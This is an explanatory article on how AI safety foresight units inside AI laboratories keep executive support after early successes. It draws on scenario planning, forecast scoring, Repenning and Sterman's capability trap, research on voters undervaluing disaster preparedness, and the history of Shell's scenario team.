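# How AI safety foresight units keep executive support after early results

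## What a foresight unit does and what it depends on

A foresight unit is a named group whose main task is to study possible futures or coming risks for an organisation's decision-makers. The practice grew out of Cold War military planning, and companies took it up in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Backler and Iny of the consulting firm BCG. An AI safety foresight unit works inside an AI laboratory, a company that builds large AI models, and studies what future models will be able to do, what risks they will bring and how they will affect society.

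A foresight unit sells nothing, and its warnings have no effect until someone with authority acts on them. It therefore depends on a sponsor, the senior executive who protects its budget and gives it access to decisions. It also depends on its mandate, the written statement of what it must do, whom it reports to and what others must do with its findings. An early result is the unit's first visible success, such as a warning that proved correct or a decision that changed. It makes attention and support easier to get for a while, but that support may not last once the result is old news.

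Schwarz and Wach (2023), in *By using strategic foresight, leaders are staying focused on opportunity*, write that foresight work assumes that changes do not come without warning and that nobody can predict the future. The first assumption makes it worthwhile to watch for signs of change, and the second is why one forecast is not enough.

### Neighbouring departments

Most large organisations already employ people who think about the future, but a foresight unit does different work from a forecasting desk or a strategy department. A forecasting desk answers a defined question with a number, such as next quarter's sales. Conventional forecasting relies on extrapolation and annual plans, which Backler, Iny and colleagues, in *Navigating the Future with Strategic Foresight*, consider best suited to slow or static change. A foresight unit may issue forecasts too, but it spends much of its effort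 working out which questions to ask. A strategy department commits the organisation to one course and allocates money accordingly, while the foresight unit is responsible for giving the strategists alternatives, including some that make the chosen course look bad.

A compliance office checks conduct against existing rules, while a foresight unit works mainly on risks that no rule covers yet. A safety research team builds methods, such as ways to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and its success depends on whether they work.

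That last boundary is less clear in AI laboratories. OpenAI's job advertisement *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* calls the Preparedness group a safety research team, but the first duty it lists is to monitor and predict what AI systems can do. The same group also keeps safeguards on schedule. A group's main task determines whether it is a foresight unit, so one that spends most of its time building safeguards does not qualify, whatever its name.

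### Scenarios, forecasts and tests

Scenario planning means preparing decisions against several different, internally consistent accounts of the future instead of one forecast. Shell has used it since the 1970s (World Economic Forum, 2025). For example, the managers of an AI laboratory might want to sign a ten-year contract for computing power. The foresight unit writes two accounts of the coming decade. In one, governments license large training runs and few companies get permission. In the other, free models catch up with paid ones within months and prices collapse. Each account must be consistent, so the second cannot also assume high profit margins. The managers then test the contract against both accounts. If it would be profitable in the first but ruin the company in the second, they can ask for a break clause after year four without having to decide which future is coming.

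A scored forecast states a probability that is later checked against the outcome. Suppose that in January the unit puts a 70% probability on a model completing a specified set of hacking tasks without human help by the end of the year. The Brier score, a standard measure, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecast therefore scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if a model completes the tasks and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if none does. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time. A single score is almost no evidence of skill, because 70% forecasts should fail three times in ten, but an average over many questions gives some evidence.

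A capability test measures what a model can do now. AI developers tie these tests to a safety framework, a set of published rules that link levels of model capability to required safeguards. A capability threshold is a level at which the framework requires a specified response. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that its Astra model meets its framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the finding meant that stronger safeguards were required.

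The foresight lay in describing the Critical level and attaching duties to it before any OpenAI model had reached it. Testing a finished model involves little foresight in itself.

### What AI laboratories ask for

Laboratories want that earlier work because safeguards take time to build. If a company first thinks about a dangerous ability when a test reveals it, the company can only delay the model or release it without protection.

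The threat modeler OpenAI wanted to hire would write threat models, which are detailed accounts of how harm could occur. Some cover misuse in biology, cyberattacks or the planning of violence. Others cover loss of control and self-improvement, which can be dangerous without anyone intending harm. The threat modeler would also forecast risks and explain to colleagues why, and when, an expensive safeguard is worth having. When OpenAI sought a head of preparedness in December 2025, the duties included anticipating harms and setting risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The power to set thresholds makes that role more than advisory, at least on paper.

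Anthropic puts more weight on social effects. Its Anthropic Institute studies jobs and the economy, new threats, the values that AI systems express, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. When it launched, it was also preparing work on forecasting AI progress. According to The Decoder, it started with about 30 people from three existing research groups. Its stated goal is to tell the world what the company learns, and Anthropic says the findings will also inform its own conduct.

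The two companies thus describe different customers. OpenAI's advertisement points mainly to colleagues who decide on safeguards, Anthropic's announcement mainly to the public. A group with many outside readers can flourish for years with little influence on the next model release. A group that writes for colleagues has nothing left if they stop reading. (Job advertisements and launch announcements are weak evidence of what staff do all day. They show what a company wants from a unit, or would like people to think it wants.)

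### From founding to the sponsor's departure

A simplified life cycle helps to place the pressures on a unit, although real units skip steps or meet them in another order.

A foresight unit begins with a sponsor, a senior executive who is worried about something, finds the money and hires a head. The unit's mandate may lack detail at this stage, because people already know that the executive listens to the unit. The unit then gets an early result when a risk it described occurs or a manager changes a plan because of one of its scenarios. For some months afterwards, colleagues invite its head to meetings.

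Once the company has dealt with the problem, the people who remember the warning turn to other work. A foresight unit can then lose support in good years as well as bad ones. *Institutionalizing Strategic Foresight* (Rohrbeck, 2024) lists reasons why organisations fail to prepare for the future. The first is good performance, because managers see little reason to invest in the long term when business is growing. The second is financial pressure, which leads managers to cut whatever looks like slack.

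A foresight unit's funding is at risk at the budget review because reviewers can see the salaries, but part of the benefit is a loss that never occurred. When the executive sponsor later leaves, the successor inherits an expense that someone else chose to support, and the unit loses any access that rested on personal trust. It then has only what its mandate puts in writing and the working habits other departments have formed with it.

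Rohrbeck also describes a longer pattern for whole companies. Stubborn entrepreneurs succeed, managers focus on the growing business and then on efficiency, the successful company becomes complacent, and it eventually cuts costs to fight decline. He says organisations "unlearn" foresight along the way. His slides support the cycle above only by analogy, because he is describing companies rather than units and calls his list of reasons a personal one.

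### Five senses of survival

A unit can survive in some respects but not others. Its name may stay on the organisation chart, its staff may stay with the company and keep working together, and it may keep its own budget. It may keep its access to decisions, meaning that its findings reach decision-makers in time to affect what they decide. Its task may also continue, even if other people now do it.

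Suppose two laboratories each have a ten-person group called Horizon. Each group forecasts dangerous capabilities every quarter, and its head attends the meetings where new models are approved.

Laboratory A abolishes Horizon, a central unit that covered the whole organisation. Eight of its ten specialists become embedded staff, working inside research or product teams. The written release procedure still requires the quarterly forecast, and one of the eight presents it at the approval meeting. Laboratory B keeps Horizon, with all its people and money, but a new chief executive moves model approval to a smaller meeting without inviting the head of Horizon, and nobody has to read the forecasts the group still writes.

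| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | lost | kept |
| Staff | eight of ten, dispersed | kept |
| Own budget | lost | kept |
| Access to decisions | kept | lost |
| Task | kept | kept, without effect |

Laboratory B's loss matters more to anyone who cares which models the company releases, though a newspaper would report that Laboratory A had closed its risk team and probably not mention Laboratory B. Laboratory A's arrangement also has a weakness, since the eight now have other duties and no budget of their own.

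Real disputes can depend on the same ambiguity. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported the disbanding of OpenAI's Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Outsiders cannot settle a disagreement like this until both sides say what they mean by a team remaining.

### How common foresight units are

The most direct figures come from a survey of 400 senior executives from the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest companies, by two German institutes, the Bavarian Foresight Institute and the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions. Schwarz and Kleine report in *Why companies must change their approach to corporate foresight* that 42% of the firms maintain a dedicated foresight unit with its own budget and staff. Another 36% embed the work in existing business functions, where it competes with other tasks. Although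 54% of the executives count as highly engaged in foresight, only 43% of firms use it for long-term strategic planning, while 81% use it for operational purposes such as setting goals.

Schwarz and Kleine give no date for these interviews, which may be older than they look. *Value Contribution of Strategic Foresight Methods for Market-Related Corporate Decisions*, by the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, describes what is probably the same survey: 400 telephone interviews and 24 longer expert interviews from December 2022, with the same partner and the same list of companies.

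Buder's *The Value of Foresight in a VUCA world* reports a lower figure from an earlier survey, in which interviewers telephoned 400 executives in Europe and the United States between March and May 2020. About 90% said that their company did foresight in some form, but only about a third worked for a company with a foresight unit that had its own staff and budget. In 57% of the companies, foresight was an extra task for people with other jobs. The later survey's 42% is not evidence of growth, because that survey covered very large companies, which can more easily afford a separate unit. Buder's sample was not representative and included listed companies with as few as 250 employees.

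Schwarz and Wach, in *Strategic foresight*, found that ad hoc work by people without foresight duties was the least common arrangement, behind dedicated staff and outside agencies. The same difference in size may explain this apparent contradiction, since all 400 companies in their study had at least 10,000 employees.

Foresight work also varies by industry. In their 2023 article, Schwarz and Wach report that 39% of such companies had worked on foresight continuously over the previous year. The figure was 56% among carmakers and 22% in finance and insurance. The sample included a little over 80 firms from each industry. In a random sample of that size, chance could move each industry's figure by about ten percentage points either way, so the gap between carmakers and finance is too large to be noise. For the 42% with dedicated units, the margin on 400 firms is about five points. Neither margin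 accounts for a more likely error, which is that executives who care about foresight are more willing to talk about it.

Organisations may also have a foresight unit without using its work. In 2020, only a third of Buder's respondents called scenario reports helpful for strategic decisions, and a fifth called scenario workshops helpful. Backler, Iny and Turner's *What Companies that Excel at Strategic Foresight Do Differently* concludes from a more recent survey of 500 organisations that foresight exercises are common, but most are simple and patchwork or rarely change decisions.

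### How far the evidence reaches

Surveys of this kind count units at one moment, so they cannot show how long units last. For example, if units last three years on average and 24% of companies without a unit start one each year, then in the long run about 42% of companies will have a unit at any given time. The share is the same if units last thirty years on average and only 2.4% of companies without a unit start one each year.

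AI laboratories hardly figure in these data. The December 2022 interviews covered finance and insurance, cars, retail, and food and agriculture. The evidence on laboratories consists only of case histories, and there are few of these because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. The publicly known cases are also skewed towards units that closed, since closures get more attention than units that keep producing forecasts each year, particularly when departing staff talk. Companies seldom publish what a unit costs or which of its warnings changed a decision.

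Claims that foresight improves financial results need similar caution. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), firms whose foresight practices matched the needs of their environment had 33% higher profitability than average and 200% higher market capitalisation. The research, by Rohrbeck and a colleague, followed companies over seven years, longer than most studies in the field, but it shows only a correlation. Profitable firms can afford foresight, and well-run firms may have both good foresight and good profits for other reasons. Backler and Iny associate a step up in foresight capability with a 5% gain in financial performance, but the companies rated themselves, and BCG advises companies on foresight. Such interests are common in a small field. One of the two professors who lead NYU Stern's *Strategic Foresight Study*, another survey of company practice, is also chief executive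 of the consulting firm that collaborates on it.

Case histories can show who said what in which meeting, but they rarely isolate a cause. If a unit closes three months after its sponsor resigns, the resignation may have caused the closure, or an earlier change in the company's direction may have caused both.

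## Why credit for early results fades, and how a unit can show its value

Suppose a foresight unit warns that a new model could help criminals break into hospital networks, and the laboratory delays the model for a month to add a safeguard. No attack follows. The finance department can estimate the lost sales, but nobody can say whether criminals would have attacked a hospital without the safeguard, so a sceptical executive may conclude that the unit delayed a harmless product.

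Preventive work is hard to credit because nobody observes what would have happened without it. An early result can hide this problem for a time, because it is often a warning that came true and everyone saw the harm. Once managers start to act on the unit's warnings, fewer warnings come true, so the unit can have less to show as it becomes more useful.

### How daily pressure crowds out prevention

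*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why organisations neglect process improvement, such as preventive maintenance and quality programmes, even when their managers believe in it. The paper draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors, and its title comes from an engineer at a car company. Time spent on process improvement, like time spent on foresight, adds nothing to that day's output.

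In their model, output depends on the hours people work and on capability, the output per hour. Capability grows slowly when people spend time on improvement and decays when they don't. When output falls short of the target, managers can press people to work more (the Work Harder loop) or have them improve the process (the Work Smarter loop). Overtime raises output at once, but only for as long as it lasts. Improvement may take a few months for a simple machine and several years for product development, but it makes every later hour yield more.

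Time spent on one remedy is not available for the other. If improvement raises output, the pressure eases and people have more time for further improvement. But if people drop improvement to meet a target, capability decays, so output falls further behind and the pressure grows. Repenning and Sterman call this the Reinvestment loop, which amplifies whichever course the organisation has already taken.

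A fourth loop, Shortcuts, usually pushes the organisation towards declining capability. A supervisor who skips maintenance gains production time immediately, and the machines keep running well because of past maintenance. By the time they start to fail, the supervisor has no time to fix the cause. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

A foresight unit could fall into this trap too. Suppose a laboratory lends its five forecasters to a product launch for three months. The launch goes faster, last quarter's threat models are still roughly right, and nothing bad happens. The managers conclude that they can do without the forecasters' usual work, and they borrow them again for the next launch.

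Managers in the trap also misread their own figures. In one of the paper's examples, a team needs six more productive hours per person per week. Under pressure, people find two hours by cutting breaks and four by quietly dropping training and improvement work. The managers see six hours' worth of extra output and attribute all of it to their toughness, overestimating its real effect threefold. Over the years, the company promotes people who rescue troubled projects, and they then favour others like themselves.

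Success doesn't reliably end the trap. In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran less of the time. A team led by Winston Ledet built a role-playing game in which players saw planned maintenance raise costs before lowering them. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants. Repenning and Sterman do not report that Du Pont chose the plants at random, so the better-run ones may have joined first. One team member predicted that managers would move people to other work as soon as the problems declined. Company-wide cost cuts then shrank the workforce and limited the programme's growth, and Ledet took early retirement.

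A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers persisted because the game had led them to expect this. A foresight unit can prepare its sponsor in the same way by saying at the start how long the first useful findings will take and what they will cost.

Foresight is at a disadvantage compared with factory maintenance, though. A neglected pump breaks within months or years, so the factory eventually learns of its mistake. A laboratory that neglects a rare danger may not learn of its mistake for decades, or may learn of it through a disaster.

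### Voters reward relief but not preparedness

Factory cases cannot show how large the credit gap is. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured one in American elections. They used more than 15,000 county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. For each county they compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending over the preceding three years. Relief spending helps people after a disaster, for instance by compensating farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending pays for such things as flood control and contingency plans. Their model was, in essence:

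vote share = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

Each spending term is the logarithm of one plus dollars per person. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected the whole country in a given election.

In the fuller version of the model, the coefficient for relief was 0.454, more than three times its standard error. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per head was associated with a gain of 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. The coefficient for preparedness was −0.136 with a standard error of 0.104, a result chance could easily produce if voters did not reward preparedness at all. Even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about 0.07, is far below the coefficient for relief.

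Preparedness was still a better use of money than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. The $7 estimate is uncertain, with a standard error that implies a range from under $2 to about $13. It is also an average, so the next project might achieve less. Yet from 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

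Voters may reward disaster relief more than preparedness partly because they prefer personal benefits, not only because averted disasters are invisible. They rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals and gave no detectable credit for collective relief such as clearing debris, which anyone can see. They also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidency, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is an unlikely explanation. Larger projects earned no more credit than small ones. Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness that put money in their hands, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals. They also had no measure of media coverage.

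Executives resemble these voters only in part. They are few, they can demand records and question the unit's head, and they decide on its budget directly, whereas a voter judges a president on everything at once. They may also lose their jobs after a disaster. But they cannot observe averted harm any better than voters can, and many move to another post before a long-term investment produces results. The voting study makes it plausible that executives undervalue foresight but does not estimate by how much. Repenning and Sterman's evidence is about managers and suggests the same, although it comes from case studies.

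### What a quiet record proves

Even a fair-minded executive can learn little from the absence of incidents. Assume that a laboratory has a 10% chance of a serious incident each year, that a good unit halves this to 5%, and that a useless unit leaves it unchanged. Ten quiet years in a row then have a probability of 0.95^10, about 60%, with the good unit and 0.90^10, about 35%, with the useless one. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two:

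(0.95 / 0.90)^10 ≈ 1.7

An executive who began at even odds should now be 63% confident that the unit works. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the laboratory would need about 55 quiet years (ln 20 / ln(0.95 / 0.90)). This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but AI models change far too fast for it to do so.

A year with an incident counts for much more than a quiet year. It is half as likely under the good unit as under the useless one, so it halves the odds that the unit works and cancels the evidence from almost 13 quiet years. Even the good unit has a 40% chance of at least one incident in a decade, so an executive who judges it by results alone could easily close it by mistake.

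A unit's effect is much easier to detect when the events it prevents are common. Suppose the laboratory expects about 20 near misses a year, such as a dangerous flaw that staff catch just before release, and a good unit would cut that to 10. If near misses occur independently, a year with exactly 10 is about 21 times as likely with a good unit as with one that has no effect. However, staff can lower the count by reporting less, and minor failures may have different causes from catastrophic ones.

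### A scenario that came true

How strongly a visible success suggests skill depends on how many attempts the unit made. Suppose each scenario from an unskilled group has a 20% chance of looking right in hindsight, and each scenario from a skilled group has a 35% chance. If a unit publishes one scenario and it looks right, a skilled group was 1.75 times as likely as an unskilled one to get that result (0.35 / 0.20).

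If each group publishes four scenarios that succeed or fail independently, the unskilled group, with a 20% chance per scenario, has a 1 − 0.80^4 = 59% chance of at least one success. The skilled group, with a 35% chance per scenario, has a 1 − 0.65^4 = 82% chance. The fact that at least one scenario came true then favours skill by only 1.4 to 1. This evidence is even weaker when the scenarios describe rival futures, as they usually do. If the four exclude one another, the unskilled group's chances add up to 80%, so a success would favour even a group that was certain to include the right future by only 1.25 to 1.

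People also retell successes such as Shell's in 1973 and mostly forget other companies' scenarios that never came true. A vague scenario fits many outcomes, especially when its writers judge the fit.

Scenario planners can fairly object that they do not claim to predict the future. But a unit that relies on this defence should show which plans changed because of its work, instead of advertising the one scenario that came true.

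### Measures that do not depend on a disaster

A unit that issues probabilities can measure their accuracy by averaging the Brier score over a set of forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A laboratory's unit might have made these five forecasts in January:

| Event by December | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A free model matches the laboratory's own | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
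| A government proposes a licensing law | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| The next model passes a set hacking test | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Outsiders defeat a new safeguard | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| A court orders a model's withdrawal | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The gaps sum to 0.51, so the score is 0.51 / 5, or about 0.10. The score means little on its own. If similar events had happened 40% of the time in the past, a clerk who wrote 40% beside every question would have scored 0.24. An executive should care about how much better the unit did than the clerk.

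Five questions are far too few to show that the unit beats the clerk. If its average advantage is 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between questions, it takes 64 independent questions before the advantage is twice its standard error. At eight questions a quarter, that takes two years, which is short compared with 55 quiet years.

The Brier score, where lower is better, discourages exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.70 but states 0.95 to get attention raises the expected score by (0.95 − 0.70)², or about 0.06. But a unit can still improve its average by choosing easy questions. If it adds ten forecasts of 99% on near-certain events, and all ten come true, its average falls from 0.10 to 0.03 without any gain in skill. The unit can address this by letting the managers who will use the forecasts choose the questions, and by reporting its advantage over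 a simple baseline for each question.

A successful warning can also hurt the unit's score. If the unit gives a break-in a 60% probability and managers then prevent it, the forecast scores a poor 0.36. Scoring works best on events that the organisation cannot influence, such as a rival's releases. For the organisation's own risks, the unit can issue conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a break-in if the laboratory adds no safeguard, and score only the forecasts whose condition is met.

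Accurate forecasts don't help an organisation unless someone uses them, so a unit also needs a decision log. For each decision, the log records what the manager intended to do, what the unit reported, what the manager then did and what the change cost. If managers record their intentions before they read the unit's findings, the unit cannot later claim credit for choices they had already made.

The log makes it possible to judge a decision without waiting for an incident. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and managers agree beforehand that it will cut the chance of a $50 million loss from 10% to 5%. The expected saving is $2.5 million, which is more than the safeguard costs, so the decision was sound given what they knew, whether or not the loss would have occurred. A unit can still game the log by inflating the probabilities, splitting one decision into six entries, or asking friendly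 managers to sign entries for changes they would have made anyway. The unit should therefore be required to list the findings that changed nothing, and someone outside it should check a sample of the entries with the managers concerned.

Lead time is the interval between the unit's warning and when the organisation would have noticed the danger anyway. Its value depends on how long the response takes. Suppose the unit warns in March of an ability that routine tests would have revealed in November, giving a lead time of eight months. If the safeguard takes ten months to build, the warning cuts the wait after November from ten months to two. But a safeguard that takes two weeks would have been ready soon after the November tests even without the warning, so the eight months add very little.

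A unit can produce impressive lead times by warning in January about everything, so each warning needs a date, a specific event and an expiry date. The unit must also report its false alarms alongside its successes. The November date is the weakest part of the calculation because it depends on a guess about what colleagues would otherwise have noticed. The date of a scheduled test or a rival's public announcement is a better reference point than the unit's own opinion.

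These records would let a fair executive judge a unit, but that does not show the records would protect its budget. According to the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, research has largely not answered how companies must organise foresight to create value.

### What companies say they gain, and what they earn

Much of the older evidence consists of opinions. Rohrbeck and Schwarz (*The value contribution of strategic foresight*, 2013) surveyed 77 large multinational firms about what they gained from formal foresight. The reported benefits include acting earlier than competitors and influencing other organisations in the firm's favour. According to a summary by Futurescreening (2013), 42% of the top-performing firms fully agreed that foresight reduces uncertainty, helps to identify opportunities and threats, and encourages discussion of strategy, compared with 21–23% of medium performers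 and 6–25% of low performers. If the three groups were about equal in size, 42% is some eleven firms and 22% about six, so a few different answers would have changed the comparison.

Such answers also depend on who gives them. Rohrbeck (2010) argued in *Corporate Foresight* that earlier studies overstated the impact of foresight work because they asked the people who did it. He interviewed 42 users of foresight instead. Users have less reason to flatter the unit, though they can still mistake an interesting workshop for a useful one.

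In *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) used financial results instead of opinions to assess the value of foresight. Their study is the source of the World Economic Forum's figure of 33% higher profitability. In autumn 2008 they invited 467 firms to complete a questionnaire; 135 took part, and 83 gave usable answers. The questions measured how developed each firm's foresight was and how much foresight its environment demanded. The two matched in 36% of firms, which were classed as "vigilant". Another 16% had more foresight than they needed ("neurotic"), and 48% had too little. The comparison with 2015 results covers only the 70 firms with profit data and the 42 with share prices.

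Vigilant firms had an average profitability of 16% in 2015, which was 33% higher than the average firm's 12%. Their market value had grown by 75% since 2008, compared with 25% for the sample. Vigilant firms made up 63% of the most profitable fifth of firms in their industries and 24% of the least profitable fifth.

Rohrbeck and Kum used 2008 figures to check whether the profits had come first, and found that the most profitable firms that year were on average less well prepared than the least profitable ones. That counts against the idea that firms buy foresight with their profits, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. A struggling firm might hire a capable chief executive who sets up a foresight unit, sells the worst divisions and hires better engineers, and the profits could come from any of these.

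The reversed pattern also undermines another of their tests, which found that 40% of vigilant firms moved up in their industry's ranking by 2015, compared with 9% of the others. If the vigilant firms tended to start lower, they had more room to rise, and poor performers tend to recover somewhat whatever they do. That recovery cannot explain why the vigilant firms ended up above average, so some of the association remains, but it rests on very few companies. One vigilant firm that fell in the ranking made up 5% of its group, so the group had about 20 firms, of which about eight moved up.

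The study's method has other weaknesses. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any difference above 15% as "significant", which is a convention, not a statistical test. They measured growth in market value from 2008, when share prices depended heavily on how badly the financial crisis had hit each firm. As case evidence of a causal link, they picked firms that had already followed the expected pattern. They also have a professional interest in the answer, since the consulting firm Rohrbeck Heger carries Rohrbeck's name and Kum worked for Deloitte. The result may still be true, but the World Economic Forum goes too far when it presents the study as a measurement of foresight's impact. Rohrbeck and Kum themselves recommend studies with larger samples that account for past performance, research spending and ownership.

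The study compares whole firms, so it doesn't show what ten people in one department contributed. The "neurotic" firms, which had more foresight than they needed, did worst in market value, with an average fall of 6%, although only a handful of them can have been in that comparison. A unit that quotes the 33% figure to ask for more staff would therefore first have to show that the company has too little foresight.

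### Support after an incident

An incident gives executives the missing half of the comparison by showing them the harm a failure does. It also raises their estimate of the danger. Suppose they considered a yearly risk of 2% and one of 10% equally likely. After one incident, they would consider the higher figure five times as likely as the lower one, and an investment they thought wasteful a month earlier would seem well worth the money.

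In January 2005, experts called California's flood defences a "ticking time bomb". Healy and Malhotra recount that large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans later that year. California's voters then approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, with 64% in favour. Two-thirds of voters in Los Angeles County supported the measure, although most of the money would protect a different part of the state.

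Healy and Malhotra found no significant link between disaster damage and preparedness spending across all counties, so only an exceptionally prominent disaster seems to shift priorities.

Concern about a risk may fade even after a disaster. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents placed repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, and some repairs had presumably been made by then, so the true fall was smaller than it looks. The city's response to an earlier hurricane is stronger evidence. After Hurricane Betsy struck in 1965, the federal government began to strengthen the city's flood defences and planned to finish in 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Katrina arrived.

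It is reasonable for credit to fade somewhat, since quiet years are evidence that the danger is smaller than people feared, but it should fade slowly. In the example of the divided executives, each quiet year shifts the odds back by a factor of 0.98 / 0.90, so they would need about 19 quiet years to return to their original odds. Budgets and attention usually shift sooner, because new problems compete for both. For the same reason, the renewed safety hiring at AI laboratories after the incidents of 2026 is weak evidence of lasting support.

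Support after an incident may also go to the wrong people. The companies Repenning and Sterman studied rewarded people who fixed urgent problems, and a laboratory that does the same may hire investigators and security engineers but no more forecasters. The incident can even count against the foresight unit, which was supposed to anticipate such events. The unit's best defence is then a dated warning in the decision log, with a note of who read it and what they decided, though this will embarrass whoever ignored the warning, who may well be the unit's sponsor.

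Healy and Malhotra mention one attempt to make preparedness popular without a disaster. In the late 1990s, the federal emergency agency gave 57 American communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness projects run with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the president's party gained 1.9 points more in those counties than elsewhere, although other differences between the counties could explain this. The new administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck the Seattle area. Observers credited the programme with limiting the damage.

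## How Shell's scenario team outlasted its first success

The oil company Shell has kept a scenario team for more than half a century. The team's first success came in October 1973, when an oil crisis began that resembled one of its scenarios. Still, *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) reports that the team has come close to closing at least three times.

The history of Shell's scenario team is only a weak test of ideas about what sustains a foresight unit, because it is a single case. A feature of the team can explain its survival only if the team had that feature when it was in danger, and the explanation would be much stronger if similar teams without the feature had closed. Shell's history provides some evidence about which features the team had when it was in danger, but almost none about whether similar teams without them closed.

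The witnesses also have a stake in the history they describe. Wilkinson spent nearly ten years on the team, and Kupers was a senior Shell executive. They interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the team, along with current and former top executives. The most influential account is *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), by the team's best-known leader. Jefferson, a colleague who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, remembers several things differently in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). The historians Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), and Turnbull, in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (2022), both used Wack's own papers. Turnbull also searched British government archives.

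### Two projects from 1965

In 1965, Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer system for planning the whole business from the oil well to the petrol station. Its plans covered six years, the first in detail and the other five in outline. That same year Jimmy Davidson, who headed economics and planning for exploration and production, asked a company veteran, Ted Newland, to start an activity called Long-Term Studies. Newland got a cubicle on the 18th floor of the London headquarters and, by his own account, almost no instructions. *Case study* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) recounts that the new activity used the scenario method of Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist.

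In his study of the year 2000, Newland warned that the world would need another 110 million barrels of oil a day by then. He thought the industry probably could not supply that much without political conflict. Davidson became Shell's first overall head of planning in 1967, and the company had a dozen of its largest businesses look ahead 15 years. Those businesses also expected spare oil to run out and the Middle Eastern producers to gain the upper hand.

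Pierre Wack was then head of planning at Shell's French company, where he had tried Kahn's method on a local question. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and France might keep its restrictive oil regime or liberalise it, which gave four scenarios. Wack found them nearly useless because they only combined uncertainties that every manager already knew. Newland already had the analysis but not the attention of the most senior executives, so Davidson brought Wack to London in about 1971 to win it.

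Shell phased out the Unified Planning Machinery in 1973. The system had started in the same year as Newland's activity, with far more fanfare. It produced figures that could prove wrong within a year or two, while Newland's outlooks covered decades. The comparison is imperfect because one was a tool and the other a group of people, but it suggests that early prestige did not decide which project would last.

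### What the scenarios contained

The team produced its first full set of four scenarios in 1971. In the first, business continued as the old system projected. In the second, producing countries tripled their tax on oil when their agreement with the companies came up for renegotiation in 1975. In the third, economies grew at half the expected rate, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power took part of oil's market. Each scenario was internally consistent, but Shell's top managers could not base any action on them.

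Wack and Newland then studied what each producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so pumping more would only turn oil into bank deposits that lost value to inflation. Indonesia needed money for its large population but had too little oil. They concluded that no country had both the reserves and the motive to pump as much as the forecasts required.

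In September 1972 the team presented top management with six scenarios in two families. In the A family, an oil shortage arrived around 1975, and the three versions differed in whether private companies, governments, or nobody dealt with it. In the B family, the world somehow had enough energy. One version required ten years of low growth, and in another, everyone muddled through.

The last B version needed three "miracles". Explorers would have to find enough oil in every region at once, producing countries would have to exhaust their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's own exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of success. If the regions were independent, the chance of success in even three of them would be 0.3³, or about 3%. Wack credited the B family with winning the managers' attention,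 since it showed them what they would have to believe to carry on as before.

In its 1973 scenarios, the team treated the shortage as certain, but its date, the size of the price rise and the reactions of governments and companies as uncertain. It added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, so that managers could see how much they would regret preparing too early. The planners told the exploration side that it would lose most of its concessions, and told refiners and marketers that theirs was about to become a low-growth industry.

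Wack describes the 1973 scenarios as a river that runs into rapids. But Jefferson, who owns the original booklets, dates the team's use of "the Rapids" to October 1974, a year after the crisis began, and credits the phrase to a colleague, Gareth Price. Wack may have simplified the order of events in hindsight. The substance of his account is better supported, because the team did write in its January 1973 booklet that it expected a break in oil prices and supply before 1980.

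### How good the warning was

The 1972 scenarios placed the shortage about two years too late and tied it to a negotiation. The actual crisis followed a war, when Arab producers cut supplies to punish Western countries for supporting Israel, and oil prices roughly quadrupled.

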